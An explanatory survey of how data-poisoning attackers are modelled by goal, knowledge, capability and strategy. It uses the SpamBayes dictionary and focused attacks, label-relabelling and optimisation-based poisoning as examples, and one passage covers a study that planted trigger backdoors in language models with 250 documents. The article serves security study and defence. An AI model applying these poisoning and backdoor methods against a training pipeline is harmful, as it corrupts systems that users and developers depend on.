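# Modelling data poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

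## Data poisoning and why an attack needs a model

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that a machine-learning model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The attack works through the training examples, so the attacker need not break into a server or find a bug in the code. Security researchers usually describe such an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. This scheme grew out of computer security research of the 2000s, and a spam filter from that period is still the easiest example of why it is needed.

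### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter learns from examples to label each email "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). In the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, Cesa-Bianchi (2026) writes each example as a pair (x, y), where x describes the item to be labelled and y is the correct label. For a spam filter, x could record which words an email contains. A collection of such pairs is a training set, which a learning algorithm uses to produce a predictor. The algorithm does this by choosing a set of parameters, written w, which are the numbers that determine how the predictor behaves. In a simple filter they might be one score per word, and in a neural network they are the connection weights.

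To choose between settings of w, the algorithm needs a measure of how bad a prediction is, called the loss. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but some mistakes can be given a larger loss than others. In one of Cesa-Bianchi's examples, marking a good email as spam has a loss of 2, letting a spam email through has a loss of 1, and a correct label has a loss of 0. A filter that marks 3 good emails as spam and lets through 10 spam emails out of 100 then has an average loss of (3 × 2 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.16. A common way to learn is to pick the w with the lowest average loss on the training set.

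A low loss on the training set does not guarantee a low loss on new mail. Developers therefore test the finished filter on examples held back from training, called the test set. They often collect both sets together and split them at random, so they are assuming that the collected data resemble future mail. An attacker who can write some of the training data can make that assumption false.

SpamBayes, an open-source filter, gets its parameters by counting rather than by minimising a loss. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a paper from 2008, give the raw spam score of a word t as

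$$P_S(t) = \frac{N_H\,N_S(t)}{N_H\,N_S(t) + N_S\,N_H(t)}$$

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and N_S(t) and N_H(t) are the numbers of each that contain t. A word that is equally common in both kinds of mail scores 0.5, and a word that occurs only in spam scores 1. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the most telling scores in an email into one number between 0 and 1. By default an email at 0.15 or below counts as ham, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything between as "unsure".

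Spam changes, so spam filters need retraining. Nelson and colleagues assume an organisation that trains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail and repeats the training periodically, for instance every week. Anyone who can send the organisation an email can therefore add an example to its training set.

### Poisoning, evasion and the kinds of poisoning

Most spammers change their emails until some get past a finished filter, and never try to influence its training. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, describes the standard tricks, which are to misspell words that give spam away and to add words typical of legitimate mail. These are evasion attacks, which change only the input and leave the parameters w as they were. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes w by changing the training data.

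A little arithmetic shows the effect. Take a mailbox with 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, in which a client's surname occurs in 20 ham emails and in no spam. Its raw score is 0. Now an attacker sends 101 junk emails that contain the surname, and the filter trains on them as spam, which they are. The score becomes

$$\frac{5000 \times 101}{5000 \times 101 + 5101 \times 20} \approx 0.83,$$

and the client's next genuine email starts with a strong mark against it. Nelson and colleagues did this to a whole language at once. In their "dictionary attack" each email carries tens of thousands of words, taken either from an English dictionary or from the most frequent words in Usenet newsgroups. With control of only 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. (The 1% counts messages. These are enormous messages, and at 2% they already held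 over six times as many words as the original mailbox.)

Evasion and poisoning occur at different stages of a system's life, but the same email can play a part in both. A trained spam filter may classify it on Monday and be retrained on it at the weekend. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) describes earlier attacks of this sort, in which contaminated inputs sent to a working filter became training data when its owner retrained it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by whether they occur at the training stage or the deployment stage. It also separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters directly.

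*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides data poisoning into three kinds. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on test inputs in general, as the dictionary attack does. A targeted attack causes errors on a specific set of inputs. For example, Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends spam full of a competitor's company, product and employee names, so that the competitor's bid lands in the spam folder. A backdoor attack trains the model to respond to a chosen trigger, such as a small patch on an image or an odd phrase in a text. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

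An ordinary test set is less likely to expose a backdoor than any other kind of poisoning, since only the attacker has a reason to put the trigger in a test. Backdoors also take little poisoned data to plant. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. Including 250 such documents made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

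### Why the attacker has to be specified

A threat model states explicitly what kind of attacker a system is meant to withstand. Without one, nobody can check a vendor's claim that its spam filter resists poisoning, because the claim doesn't specify what kind of attacker the filter resists.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. No experiment counts against the claim if the defender may decide afterwards which attacks were fair, and the claim is false from the start if every attack is fair. The paper is about evasion, where researchers had broken most published defences, but its reasoning also applies to poisoning. If every poisoning attack is fair, the attacker may write the entire training set, and no learning algorithm can recover the right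 w from data that contain nothing true.

Two attackers on the same SpamBayes installation can have different capabilities. The first, whom Nelson and colleagues study, can only send mail. This attacker can write any text in the body of an email but cannot control its headers, and is certain that the filter will train on the email as spam. The second can do all that and can also relabel stored mail, perhaps through a stolen administrator account.

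Suppose both attackers want to get an advertisement for a pill into people's inboxes. The pill's name occurs in 500 of the 5,000 stored spam emails and in 5 of the 5,000 ham emails, so its raw score is 0.990. The sender can barely lower that score, because every email the sender contributes counts as spam. Emails that mention the pill raise the score, and 400 emails that leave it out lower it only to 0.989. The second attacker changes the label from spam to ham on 400 of the 500 stored spam emails that name the pill. This lowers the score to 0.22 and also lowers the scores of the other words in the advertisement.

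So a filter can be nearly immune to one of these attackers and highly vulnerable to the other, even if the code, the mailbox and the attacker's goal are the same. Nelson and colleagues knew that they had restricted their attacker, and remark that attack emails labelled as ham could allow more powerful attacks that place spam in the inbox. Their own attacker must instead make the filter misfile so much good mail that the victim switches it off and sees all the spam.

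Relabelling is also a realistic capability. Many mail services let users report a message as "not spam", which labels it. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's experience, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly flag huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

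Whether a defence works can also depend on the attacker's goal and capabilities. Nelson and colleagues propose a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new email, it trains a small filter on 20 stored messages, once with the email and once without, and compares the errors on 50 other stored messages. It repeats this five times with fresh samples and rejects the email if including it does significant damage on average. In a preliminary experiment, RONI caught every dictionary-attack email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It could not identify the emails aimed at a competitor's bid, because their damage falls on one future message and may not show up in tests on stored messages. Nelson and colleagues do not test RONI against an attacker who relabels stored mail. It may be unreliable there, because it judges new mail by the labels on old mail, which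 this attacker can change.

The claim that SpamBayes with RONI resists poisoning is therefore true for one attacker, false for another and untested for a third, so it is useful only if it specifies the attacker.

Naming the attacker also settles what counts as refuting a defence's claim. Carlini and colleagues hold that anyone trying to break a defence should stay within the defence's stated threat model. A successful attack from outside it may be worth knowing about, but it does not contradict the claim. A defender can therefore choose an attacker that is easy to defeat. A guarantee against people who can only send mail is of little use to an organisation where fifty employees can edit the archive. A threat model makes a claim testable, but showing that it describes the attackers a system will really meet takes separate evidence.

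Two recent papers on language models show that whether a defence helps can depend on a few details of the attacker model. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning during instruction tuning (the stage at which a model learns to follow requests), lets the attacker add a small number of instruction-and-response pairs to the training data. The attacker cannot alter the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), the attacker has no access to the developer's datasets or code, and neither knows nor controls which web pages the developer will collect, but can run publicly released filtering tools on a text while preparing it. Vetting every contributor of instruction data would help against the first attacker but not the second.

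### The four parts and the notation

Carlini and colleagues list three things that a threat model typically covers: the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Biggio and Roli use the same three and derive a fourth from them. In plain words:

- The attacker's goal is the harm that the attacker wants to cause.
- The attacker's knowledge is what the attacker knows, or can only estimate, about the target system and its data.
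- The attacker's capability is which data or training steps the attacker can change, how many of them and how far.
- The attack strategy is the manipulation that serves the goal best, given the knowledge and within the capability.

The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability are assumptions that an analyst has to state and defend. In principle, the analyst can then calculate the attacker's strategy from them by solving an optimisation problem.

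A handful of symbols, which follow Biggio and Roli, keeps the pieces apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| D | the clean training data, n pairs (x, y) | stored mail that the attacker leaves alone |
| D_c | the attacker's samples before manipulation | ordinary junk emails |
| D′_c | the same samples after manipulation | the junk emails with a dictionary pasted in |
| w | the parameters that training produces | the word scores |
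| L(D, w) | the loss of a model with parameters w on the data D | the cost of its mistakes on that mail |

The victim trains on D and D′_c together, usually without knowing which set each example belongs to, and obtains w. For the attacker who relabels stored mail, D_c also includes the emails to be relabelled, with their original labels, and D′_c includes the same emails with their new labels.

Other authors use different letters, and θ in particular causes confusion. Cinà and colleagues use it for the model's parameters, while Biggio and Roli use it for the attacker's knowledge and write w for the parameters.

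## Where the four parts came from in computer security

The attacker in machine learning threat models comes from cryptography. Between 2006 and 2014, researchers at Berkeley, in Germany and at the University of Cagliari developed this idea of an attacker into the four-part model, which later authors have kept revising.

### The adversary in cryptography

In cryptography, the adversary is an idealised opponent who tries to stop the users of a system from keeping their data private, intact and available. Cryptographers analyse security as a game between the users and this opponent, whose powers they fix in advance. A passive adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than the users intended, while an active one may also break the protocol, for instance by injecting false messages. Some analyses limit the adversary's computing time. Cryptographers also specify what the adversary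 can see, from intercepted ciphertext alone to the encryptions of messages the adversary has chosen. A claim of security then covers one class of adversary. Cryptographers measure success by the adversary's advantage, which is how much more likely the adversary is to break the system than somebody who guesses.

The standard triad of properties to protect in information security is confidentiality, integrity and availability. Harms to a learning system are classified by the same three properties, although confidentiality was added five years after the other two.

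Cryptography also has a rule about what the adversary knows. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One is that the system must stay secure even if the enemy steals it, as long as the key stays secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume the enemy has their design, though they don't have to publish it.

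The principle is harder to apply to a spam filter than to a cipher, because it is less clear what the key is. The learning algorithm is clearly part of the design, so the attacker is assumed to know it. The nearest equivalent to a key is the training data, together with the parameters that the algorithm computes from them. Unlike a cipher key, these were not drawn at random and kept secret by the owner, and outsiders wrote much of the mail. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, assume that the learning algorithm is common knowledge. They add that it is unclear how much a defender gains by trying to keep the training set secret, because an attacker who knows anything about the problem already knows something about the data.

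### Three axes for attacks on learning

That paper's running example is a network intrusion detection system that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags the rest. Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for attempts on the learner and call an attempt on the computers it protects an "intrusion". They classify attacks along three axes.

- **Influence.** Causative attacks work through the training data, as poisoning does. Exploratory attacks, which include evasion, probe or exploit the finished system.
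- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets hostile input accepted as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity.** This is a continuous spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate attacks.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a longer treatment by the same group, points out that the axes are independent, so they give at least eight classes of attack. One of its examples of a causative integrity attack is a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that scores single words cannot tell the two apart, so training on the harmless version as ham helps the pitch get through later. The attack works only if the filter files the first email as ham and retrains before the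 campaign starts. Nelson and colleagues studied a sender whose mail always counted as spam, so that sender could not use this attack.

Different attacks can have the same position on all three axes. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability, and so is an attack by an administrator who relabels half the archive. The axes don't specify how many emails the attacker can send, what the attacker knows about the mailbox, or which words would do the most damage.

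### Computing the best attack

Barreno and colleagues worked out one attack completely, against a deliberately simple detector that treats each event as a point in space. The detector accepts only the points within a fixed distance R of the average of its training data, and retrains on the points it has accepted. The attacker knows everything about the detector and wants it to accept a point G that lies far outside this sphere. The best place for an attack point is on the surface of the sphere in the direction of G, because the detector rejects anything further out.

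If the average currently rests on n points, one attack point moves it by R/(n+1), the next by R/(n+2), and so on. Each step is shorter than the one before. Starting from N genuine points, an attacker who wants to shift the average by d times the radius needs a number m of attack points with

$$m \geq N\,(e^{d} - 1).$$

For N = 1,000, a shift of one radius takes about 1,700 points and a shift of five radii about 147,000.

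*A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning* (Laskov and Kloft, 2009) turned this sort of calculation into a general method, which *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) set out in four steps. First, the analyst formally describes the learner and the attack, including the attacker's objective and knowledge of the algorithm, its parameters and its current state. Second, the analyst specifies the constraints, such as the share of traffic the attacker controls. Third, the analyst finds the optimal attack, by proof or numerically. Fourth, the analyst derives a bound on what the attacker can gain from it.

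Their own target is a similar detector that keeps only a fixed number n of points so that it can follow real changes in the traffic. This limit removes most of its protection. Under their simplest rule for discarding points, each new point in effect replaces one at the current average, so every attack point moves the centre by the full R/n. With n = 1,000, shifting the centre by five radii takes 5,000 attack points, compared with 147,000 for the detector with unlimited memory.

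A limit on the attacker's capability can more than make up for this. Suppose the attacker supplies only a share ν of the traffic and the rest is genuine. Attack points push the centre towards G, while genuine points pull it back to where it started, and the pull grows as the centre moves away. Under the same forgetting rule, push and pull balance on average at a displacement of

$$d = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

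radii. An attacker with 5% of the traffic therefore gets the centre to shift by about 0.05 radii, however long the attack goes on. This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all genuine traffic, which becomes doubtful once the centre has moved a long way. Kloft and Laskov begin with that assumption too. They later drop it and add a limit on the false alarms that an attack may cause. They conclude that suitable constraints put a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain, and their experiments on real web traffic bear the bounds out.

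Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments can't establish security, because security concerns what might happen and experiments measure what happens on average. A proved bound covers every attack that respects the constraints, but their proofs rely on the geometry of a very simple detector, and most classifiers don't allow such clean proofs. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) applies the same general approach to a popular classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Its attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, which the paper concedes is generally unrealistic but defends as a worst case. The attacker has to search for good poisoning points numerically, following the gradient of the victim's error. This search may miss the best attack, so it gives a minimum for the damage an attacker could do, whereas Kloft and Laskov's bounds give a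 maximum.

### Knowledge becomes separate from capability

The threat model Barreno and colleagues published in 2010 has only two parts, the attacker's goal, or incentives, and the attacker's capabilities. The goal is expressed as a cost function, which assigns the attacker a cost or benefit for each label the classifier might give each item. For simplicity, the paper mostly assumes that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree. Two of the old axes now describe this function. The security violation determines which errors cause harm, and specificity determines how many items they concern. Influence belongs with capability because it describes whether the attacker can affect the training data.

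The paper treats knowledge as one of the attacker's capabilities. In the same passage, it assumes that the attacker knows the training algorithm, often knows some or all of the information in the training set, and can generate data. Where these assumptions might be wrong, the paper prefers "erring on the side of overestimating the attacker's capabilities", which it describes as common practice in security research.

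But an attacker's knowledge and capability can vary independently. An eavesdropper may read every packet that a detector trains on without being able to change one, and a spammer can fill a mailbox without reading a message in it. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, discuss knowledge and capability separately. They also add privacy violations to the taxonomy, which completes the traditional security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

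Their discussion of capability starts with what the application allows. The sender of an email controls its content but not its route or arrival time. Users in a small organisation are unlikely to mislabel their own mail on purpose, but many users of a web mail service may be malicious, as later happened in the campaigns against Gmail's filter. Their discussion also covers two ways to limit an attacker. An insertion model lets the attacker write a small number of training examples freely, which suits spam. An alteration model lets the attacker change any example but limits the total amount of change. They use the alteration model for a detector that watches traffic volumes on the links of a backbone network, where an attacker can add to other people's traffic but cannot write a whole example alone.

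For that detector they compare three attackers who add junk traffic during training to hide a later denial-of-service attack. One knows nothing about the traffic, another sees the current volume on a single link, and the third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know as much as the third, but that case shows the most this kind of poisoning can achieve. The attacker who sees one link increased the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28% by raising average traffic by 10%. The comparison still does not fully separate knowledge from capability, because the three attackers are described as differing in resources as well as in knowledge.

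Huang and colleagues also model the contest as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker then responds, possibly knowing the choice. This order of play is another form of Kerckhoffs's principle. The one key-like secret they consider is a random component in training, such as a random starting state, but they know of no strong guarantee that it provides.

They are more cautious than the 2010 paper about assuming the worst. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly, and a model built around such an attacker may be too pessimistic. If the designer underestimates the attacker, the system fails in use, but a designer who overestimates the attacker will probably reject a system that would have worked, or spend money on unnecessary protection. Rejecting a mail filter that would have worked can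 be a serious loss, since the alternative is to live with the spam.

### The arms race the model was built for

By this point researchers had evaluated many attacks, but nearly always with procedures made for one application, which the designer of a new system could not easily reuse. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, wanted a general procedure for the design stage. Their argument for it starts from how contests between attackers and defenders usually develop.

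Around 2005, for example, spammers began to put their text into attached images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and with signatures of known spam images. Spammers then defeated both by adding random noise to the images. Researchers turned to classifiers that learn from visual features, and the volume of image spam later fell. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, warn against attributing the decline entirely to the classifiers, because image spam also cost more to produce and send.

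In a reactive arms race, the attacker studies the current defence and finds a way round it, then the designer studies the new attack and updates the classifier, usually by retraining it on new samples or adding features. The designer always responds after the attack, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

In a proactive arms race, the designer works out the most relevant threats before release, simulates the attacks, measures the damage, adds countermeasures where necessary and repeats the process with the improved system. Biggio, Fumera and Roli link this to security by design, which means building a system to be secure without relying on the attacker's ignorance of important details. The opposite is security by obscurity, which relies on keeping such details hidden. Biggio, Corona and colleagues allow some secrets if the designer can justify each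 one.

If the designer has already closed the easy routes, the attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find another, so the classifier should stay useful for longer. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a measured result. Biggio, Corona and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary. They also cite earlier work by some of them which found that, in certain abstract models, a reactive defender with a suitable online learning method can compete with a proactive one. Even so, a designer who wants to test a system before anyone has attacked it has to simulate attackers, which requires a model of them.

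### The four-part model of 2014

Biggio and colleagues build this model by organising earlier ideas. They assume that the attacker pursues a goal rationally, given some knowledge of the classifier and some capability to manipulate data. They express the goal as an objective function that the attacker optimises. This function depends on the security violation and the specificity of the attack, which are two axes of the Berkeley taxonomy. They place the remaining axis, influence, under capability. Biggio, Corona and colleagues credit Laskov and Kloft with the idea of stating the goal as a function.

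Each of the other three parts comes with its own checklist:

- **Knowledge** covers the training data (k.i), the feature set by which the classifier describes each item (k.ii), the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function it produces (k.iii), the trained decision function and its parameters (k.iv), and any feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it returns for items that the attacker submits (k.v).
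- **Capability** covers the attack's influence, causative or exploratory (c.i), whether and how far the attack changes the class priors, meaning the shares of legitimate and malicious items (c.ii), how many and which samples of each class the attacker controls (c.iii), and which features the attacker can change and how far (c.iv).
- **Strategy** covers how the attack changes the class priors (a.i), what fraction of each class it affects (a.ii), and how it manipulates the features (a.iii).

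The strategy items correspond to the capability items c.ii, c.iii and c.iv, and describe what the attacker chooses to do within the limits those items set. For example, an analyst might record under c.iv that a spammer can put any words in the body of an email, and then list under a.iii the words this spammer actually uses.

The assumption of rationality connects the lists, because a rational attacker picks the manipulation that scores highest on the objective function. The analyst's calculation is only as good as its inputs. If the analyst gets the goal wrong, the calculation gives the best attack for a goal the attacker doesn't have.

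To use the model, the analyst picks a goal, fills in the knowledge and capability lists, and solves the resulting optimisation problem. The analyst then builds training and test sets that contain the attack, measures the classifier's performance on them, and repeats the exercise with stronger or weaker attackers. Because knowledge and capability are listed separately, the analyst can give the attacker more knowledge while holding capability fixed, and see how much the extra knowledge changes the result. The procedure produces a measurement instead of the proved bound that Laskov and Kloft's method gives, so it can be used on almost any classifier. However, the result is guaranteed only for the attacks that the analyst simulated.

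### Revisions since 2014

The 2014 model assumed two classes, legitimate and malicious. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, extended it to classifiers with more. If a system reads handwritten digits, an attacker who wants it to misread a 3 may insist on an 8 or may accept anything but a 3. They call this error specificity and add it to the goal. They also write the attacker's knowledge as a single object, θ = (D, X, M, w), which holds the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Feedback drops out of the list. A feasible set Φ(D_c), containing every permitted modification of the attacker's initial samples D_c, takes over the details of capability. The strategy then fits on one line:

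$$D_c^{\star} \in \arg\max_{D'_c \in \Phi(D_c)} A(D'_c, \theta)$$

Here A is the attacker's objective function. The best attack is the permitted dataset with the highest value of A, as estimated from what the attacker knows.

Later the same year, Biggio and Roli added a setting they call zero knowledge and gave the levels of knowledge the now common labels white-box, gray-box and black-box. They also changed the meaning of "surrogate learner". Muñoz-González and colleagues use the term for the case where the attacker has the real training data but not the algorithm, while Biggio and Roli use it for the case where the attacker has neither, so results for the two are not directly comparable.

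Cinà and colleagues narrowed the model to poisoning and changed more of its content. They distinguish whether the victim trains a model from scratch, fine-tunes an existing one, or outsources all training to a third party, who may be the attacker. They removed the separate entry for the feature set from the list of what the attacker may know. They added an entry for the test data, because some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance which inputs the model should misclassify. They also describe the defender by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

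Their use of "strategy" departs furthest from the 2014 model. It covers both perturbations that the attacker finds by optimisation and backdoor triggers, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face, that the attacker can choose without optimisation. They note that these triggers take less computing but may be less effective and easier to detect. For such attacks, the strategy no longer follows from the other three parts, so the analyst has to specify it too.

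| Version | How it describes the attacker | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Influence, violation, specificity | Sorts attacks on learners along three axes |
| Laskov and Kloft, 2009 | Constraints, optimal attack, bound on impact | Computes the best attack |
| Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Goal and capabilities | Adds a threat model, with knowledge inside capabilities |
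| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | Three axes, capabilities, knowledge | Treats knowledge separately and adds privacy violations |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2014 | Goal, knowledge, capability, strategy | Derives the strategy from the other three parts |
| Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2017 | The same four | Adds error specificity, θ and Φ |
| Biggio and Roli, 2017 | The same four | Adds zero knowledge and the white-, gray- and black-box labels |
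| Cinà and colleagues, 2022 | The same four, plus a matching defender | Adds training settings, knowledge of test data and types of trigger |

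## The attacker's goal

In the four-part model, the analyst writes the attacker's goal as a function A, which has a higher value for a more successful attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues name three components that the analyst has to decide before writing A: what kind of harm the attacker wants, which inputs the harm should affect and which wrong outputs count.

- **Security violation** is the kind of harm. In an integrity violation, malicious activity gets past the system while normal operation continues. In an availability violation, the system stops working properly for legitimate users. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains private information about the system, its users or its data.
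- **Attack specificity** concerns the inputs. A targeted attack aims at a particular set of inputs, such as one user's mail, and an indiscriminate attack aims at any input.
- **Error specificity** concerns the outputs. An error-specific attacker wants one particular wrong output, and an error-generic attacker accepts any wrong output.

### Two goals for the same spam filter

The dictionary and focused attacks on SpamBayes cause the same security violation, a loss of availability, but differ in attack specificity. The dictionary attack targets all legitimate mail, while the focused attack targets one expected email, such as a competitor's bid.

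Nelson and colleagues write both goals as one objective. The attacker chooses the words of an attack email a so that the next legitimate email gets the highest possible spam score on average. The function to maximise is

$$A = \sum_{m} p(m)\, I(m, a)$$

Here m is a legitimate email that might arrive next, p(m) is its probability, and I(m, a) is the spam score that m receives after the filter has trained on a. Adding a word to a raises only that word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers an email's score. The attacker should therefore include every word that m might contain. If every combination of words is equally likely, this means every possible word, and a dictionary is a practical approximation. If the attacker knows the email in advance, the words in that email are enough.

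The dictionary attack has two word lists, one of 98,568 words from the Aspell spell checker and one of 90,000 from Usenet. They share about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also has the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues report results for mailboxes of about 1,000 messages, 1% of them attack emails. The Usenet version sent 24% of legitimate mail to the spam folder and made the filter unsure about another 29%. The corresponding figures were 12% and 23% for the Aspell version, and 83% and 12% for an idealised attack containing every possible word.

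To test the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and let the attacker guess each word of a target with a fixed probability. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words and sent 300 emails to a 5,000-message mailbox changed the classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives the 300 emails as 16% of the original mailbox, but they are 6%.) The 2010 experiments with 1% attack emails, averaged over 35 targets, give a finer breakdown:

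| Share of the target's words guessed | Target classified as ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses half the words succeeds 23% of the time if success means the email goes to the spam folder, and 94% of the time if an "unsure" label also counts. The right figure depends on the victim's email program. Some programs move unsure mail to a separate folder, and others leave it in the inbox, where the victim will probably read the competitor's bid. The analyst therefore has to decide which outcomes count as success before measuring how often the attack works.

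Attacks with the narrower goal were also harder to detect. In the same experiments, the RONI defence rejected only 7% to 25% of the focused attack's emails, depending on how many words the attacker had guessed.

Nelson and colleagues describe p as the attacker's knowledge of the next email, but p also expresses part of the goal, because it determines which emails the attack is meant to affect. A contractor who wants to block one bid but cannot guess any of its words still has a targeted goal, even if the dictionary attack is their best option. The four-part model represents the goal and the knowledge separately, as A and θ.

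### From a goal to a function

For classifiers in general, Muñoz-González and colleagues build A from the loss. An error-generic attacker maximises

$$A = L(D_{val}, w)$$

where D_val is a set of clean, correctly labelled examples that the attacker sets aside to estimate the damage, and w are the parameters that result from training on the poisoned data. The victim chooses w to get a low loss on the training data. The attacker chooses the poisoned part of that data so that the same w has a high loss on clean data.

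An error-specific attacker maximises

$$A = -L(D'_{val}, w)$$

where D′_val contains the same inputs with the labels that the attacker wants the model to give. The minus sign is there because the attacker wants a low loss on those labels.

Suppose a system for reading handwritten digits is given an image of an 8, and the loss on a label is −ln of the probability the model gives to that label. After one attack, the model gives a probability of 0.2 to "8", 0.7 to "5" and 0.1 to "3". After another, it gives 0.2 to "8", 0.1 to "5" and 0.7 to "3". The loss on the true label is 1.61 in both cases, so an error-generic attacker has no reason to prefer either attack. An attacker who wants the 8 read as a 3 would prefer the second, because the loss on the label "3" is 0.36 after it, compared with 2.30 after the first.

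Earlier work did not need this distinction because it dealt with only two classes. If the only labels are spam and ham, every misclassified ham email becomes spam. When the loss is the fraction of errors, reversing all the labels turns a loss of L into 1 − L, so the two functions rank attacks in the same order. Barreno and colleagues knew in 2010 that SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", but left systems with more than two classes to future work because the analysis of errors does not extend to them easily. A classifier of the ten digits can mistake one digit for another in 90 ways, so the goal has to specify which of these errors the attacker wants.

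Muñoz-González and colleagues tried both functions on a digit classifier trained on 1,000 images. In the error-generic attack, poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the overall error rate. The damage was similar across the ten digits, although some, such as 5, were easier to attack. In the error-specific attack, they wanted 8s to be read as 3s, so their validation set contained only 8s labelled "3". Poisoning less than 4% of the training data raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to about 50%, mostly because 8s were read as 3s. The other digits were largely unaffected, even though the function had no term for keeping their error rates low. An attacker who wants to spare the other digits can add them to D′_val with their correct labels.

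The loss is only a stand-in for the number of errors. Since −ln of a probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, an attacker can raise A by making the model more confident in answers that are already wrong. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) uses the error-generic function on seven datasets with 10% poisoned data. Random label flips lowered average accuracy from 0.96 to 0.90, and optimised poisoned examples lowered it to 0.88. On one task, telling apart the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6, the loss was 0.44 with random flips and 0.50 with optimised examples, but accuracy was 0.88 with both.

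### Which errors make a system unavailable

The meaning of an availability violation has changed several times. In a security classifier, a false positive is a harmless item flagged as hostile, and a false negative is a hostile item let through. The 2006 definition by Barreno and colleagues counted both kinds of error. Two years later Nelson and colleagues equated availability with false positives, and the 2010 paper used the phrase "usually via false positives". Huang and colleagues give both the broad and the narrow definition on the same page. Muñoz-González and colleagues partly returned to the 2006 definition by counting any increase in classification error as a possible availability violation. The narrow definition is hard to apply to their digit classifier because no digit is the hostile one, so "false positive" has no obvious meaning.

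Overall error can understate the harm an attack does to a spam filter. Without an attack, SpamBayes correctly classified 97% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam in the 2010 experiments. After the Aspell dictionary attack, it correctly classified only 66% of legitimate mail but 98% of spam, because the attack had raised the spam scores of words in general. If half of all mail is spam, overall accuracy drops only from 88.5% to 82%, but a third of legitimate mail is misclassified. Barreno and colleagues consider a filter unusable once 10% of legitimate mail goes to spam.

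Counting only false positives can also mislead. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that adjusts the filter's two thresholds to the scores it finds in the training data. Under dictionary attacks, the defended filter sent no legitimate mail to the spam folder, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when only 1% of the messages were attack emails. The user then had to sort the spam by hand. That result would have satisfied a spammer who launched the attack to get advertisements seen. The cost function in the 2010 threat model can handle both cases because it weights each kind of error separately.

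### Whether the components are independent

Barreno and colleagues hold that their axes are independent, and their spam examples include a poisoning attack for each combination of security violation and specificity:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One particular spam email gets through | The filter blocks one particular legitimate email |
| Indiscriminate | Any one of many variants of a spam email gets through | The filter blocks legitimate mail in general |

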